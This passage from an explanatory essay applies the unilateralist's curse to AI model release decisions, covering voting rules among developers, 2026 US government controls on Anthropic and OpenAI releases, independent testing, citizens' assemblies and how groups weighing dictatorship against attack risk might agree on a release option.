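If five developers each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The most optimistic developer decides the outcome, even if the average estimate is accurate.

One of the paper's examples resembles the dispute over open weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help more countries get the bomb, but thought secrecy was worse because it let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

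The same problem arises in reverse when any one gatekeeper can block an action. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four support. If five gatekeepers must all approve a release, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there is a 67% chance that at least one will block it.

The table compares three rules for five judges who each make the wrong decision 20% of the time, independently of one another.

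| Approval needed for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least three judges | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All five judges | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote works well here because the judges' errors tend to cancel out. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will be wrong together, and every rule will fail 20% of the time. A vote among companies also works only if the outvoted companies obey it.

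A developer can correct for the curse without consulting anyone by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, possible actions are as likely to be good as bad, and estimation errors are about as large as the differences in true value. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead on any positive estimate. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and if four can act, each should wait for an estimate above 1 standard deviation. The benefit depends on the others doing the same, and a company racing its rivals may not wait for stronger evidence.

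Bostrom and colleagues admit that history gives their advice uncertain support, since dissidents acting alone have often brought about progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to dissent that they benefited from more of it. The curse is also more serious for irreversible actions, such as publishing weights.

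Ellsberg's case also shows that the outcome can depend on who votes. A vote among officials with access would have kept the papers secret, but a vote among the public might not have. A vote among the AI companies able to build a dangerous model would exclude any that had stopped development because they thought the model too risky. It would also exclude nearly everyone whom an attack or a dictatorship would harm.

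### Washington as gatekeeper

In 2026 the US government began deciding when some models could be released. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models before release. The White House had called off an earlier signing ceremony after technology leaders objected to the draft. Lawfare notes a fear that voluntary review would become licensing, and says the final order shortened the access period from the 90 days in the draft. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, and Just Security points out that it cited no law that would have allowed such licensing.

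Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees. The administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac. No other agencies formally reviewed the decision, and a Commerce official told Congress that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department later authorised access for named partners, and Fable was available worldwide again by July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

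On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to companies that the government had approved, about 20 of them according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a memo quoted by The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI had concluded that the model was below its Critical threshold for hacking. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept good tools from defenders and other users. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

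CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In November they refused to hand over key documents about it, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or who has seen it.

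After these steps, a developer eager for customers could no longer count on releasing a model whenever it liked, and the government could consider harms to people who were not the developer's customers. But a few officials could now block decisions that several rival companies had been making separately. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* repeats a Politico report that named seven officials involved in the White House's first discussions of its response to Mythos. The head of the federal AI testing centre held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

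Those officials have conflicts of interest too. The government buys AI, and the Pentagon has been fighting Anthropic in court. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical president who secretly gives his own party early access to a model before an election, or delays a competitor of a company his family has invested in. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand concessions from developers in return for approval. These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but secrecy makes such abuses hard to detect.

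The government's involvement did more to shift part of the decision to the state than to spread it more widely. Companies could still withhold models, and officials could now block them, but the public gained no regular way to see the reasons for these decisions or challenge them. The new controls also did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights in July.

### Four remedies

Independent testers can correct a developer's biased account of what its model can do, but they can't decide how much each risk matters. They have mostly tested for misuse, not for how much withholding a model would concentrate power. They may also be too cautious if people would blame them for missing a danger but not for a useful model that was never released.

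Testers also need independence from the government. The federal testing centre had no role in the June order, an omission that a former government lawyer called "hard to ignore" in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the White House then told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The centre did publish its joint assessment of the Chinese model K3 in July. By November, officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A centre in that position can check a company's claims but is poorly placed to contradict the White House.

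Publishing the estimates and weights would make it harder for a developer to adjust them to fit a decision. The developer would state how much it thinks a release would change each risk and how many times worse it considers one harm than the other. Anyone could then substitute different numbers. If the developer counted a dictatorship as eight times as bad as an attack when it released one model, and three times as bad when it withheld the next, it would have to explain the change. Publication would not remove bias within the range of reasonable estimates, and some evidence about weapons would have to remain secret.

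Requiring several separate approvals protects against one reckless or corrupt decision-maker, but it blocks more models that are safe. Approvals from three agencies under the same president give little protection against that president. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress overturn the decision. The president could then stop a dangerous release quickly, and a mistaken or abusive block would be easier to undo.

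A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make a recommendation. Greenblatt gave an informed and representative assembly as an example of a body that could legitimately decide whether to publish a dangerous model. Most members would have no shares in the developer and no election to win, so an assembly could correct the conflict of interest in setting the weights. It would still depend on experts for the estimates, and whoever chose the experts could steer it. Random selection could also produce an assembly whose majority disagreed with the public's. If 45% of the public favoured publishing, a random assembly of 100 people would have a majority in favour about 13% of the time. A national assembly would also exclude foreigners, who could die in the same pandemic.

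An assembly would probably be too slow to judge every model, since open models can catch up with closed ones in months. It could instead set the weights in advance, for example by deciding that a dictatorship is two to five times as bad as a certain kind of attack. Independent testers would supply the estimates for each model, and a regulator would apply the weights to them. No single body would then control both the estimates and the weights, though courts or a legislature would need to oversee the regulator.

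### Agreeing on an option without agreeing on the weights

People with different values can support the same release. The table uses the invented risks from earlier for four options. Each row multiplies the risk of a dictatorship by how many times worse than an attack a group thinks it would be, then adds the risk of an attack. Lower totals are better.

| Weight on dictatorship | Internal use, strong security | Selected users | Guarded public access | Open weights |
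|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 6.5 | 13.25 |
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 15 |
| 1.9 | 19.1 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 92 | 73 | 65 | 62 |

The groups with weights of 0.6 and 1.9 both prefer release to selected users, even though one gives dictatorship more than three times as much weight as the other. Everyone with a weight between 0.5 and 2 can agree on that option without settling which weight is right.

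Their agreement still depends on the estimates. Suppose new tests showed that giving selected users access would raise the risk of an attack to 6 chances in 100,000 instead of 3. The group at 0.6 would switch to internal use, and the group at 1.9 to guarded public access. If the groups had recorded the option they agreed on but not their reasons, the split would come as a surprise.

Groups can't agree on a best option when their weights lie on opposite sides of a point where the ranking changes. For example, the group with a weight of 0.25 prefers internal use, while the group with a weight of 10 prefers open weights. A group that rejects any added risk of mass death, whatever the benefit, has no weight in the table and can agree only to an option that adds no such risk.

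If the groups can't agree, a vote can still produce a decision. Suppose the groups at 0.25, 1.9 and 10 have one vote each. The selected-users option beats each of the other three options by two votes to one, because it is the middle group's first choice. But the group at 10 gets only its third choice, and has little reason to accept the result if it thinks the risk estimates came from the company that wants to keep the model closed.
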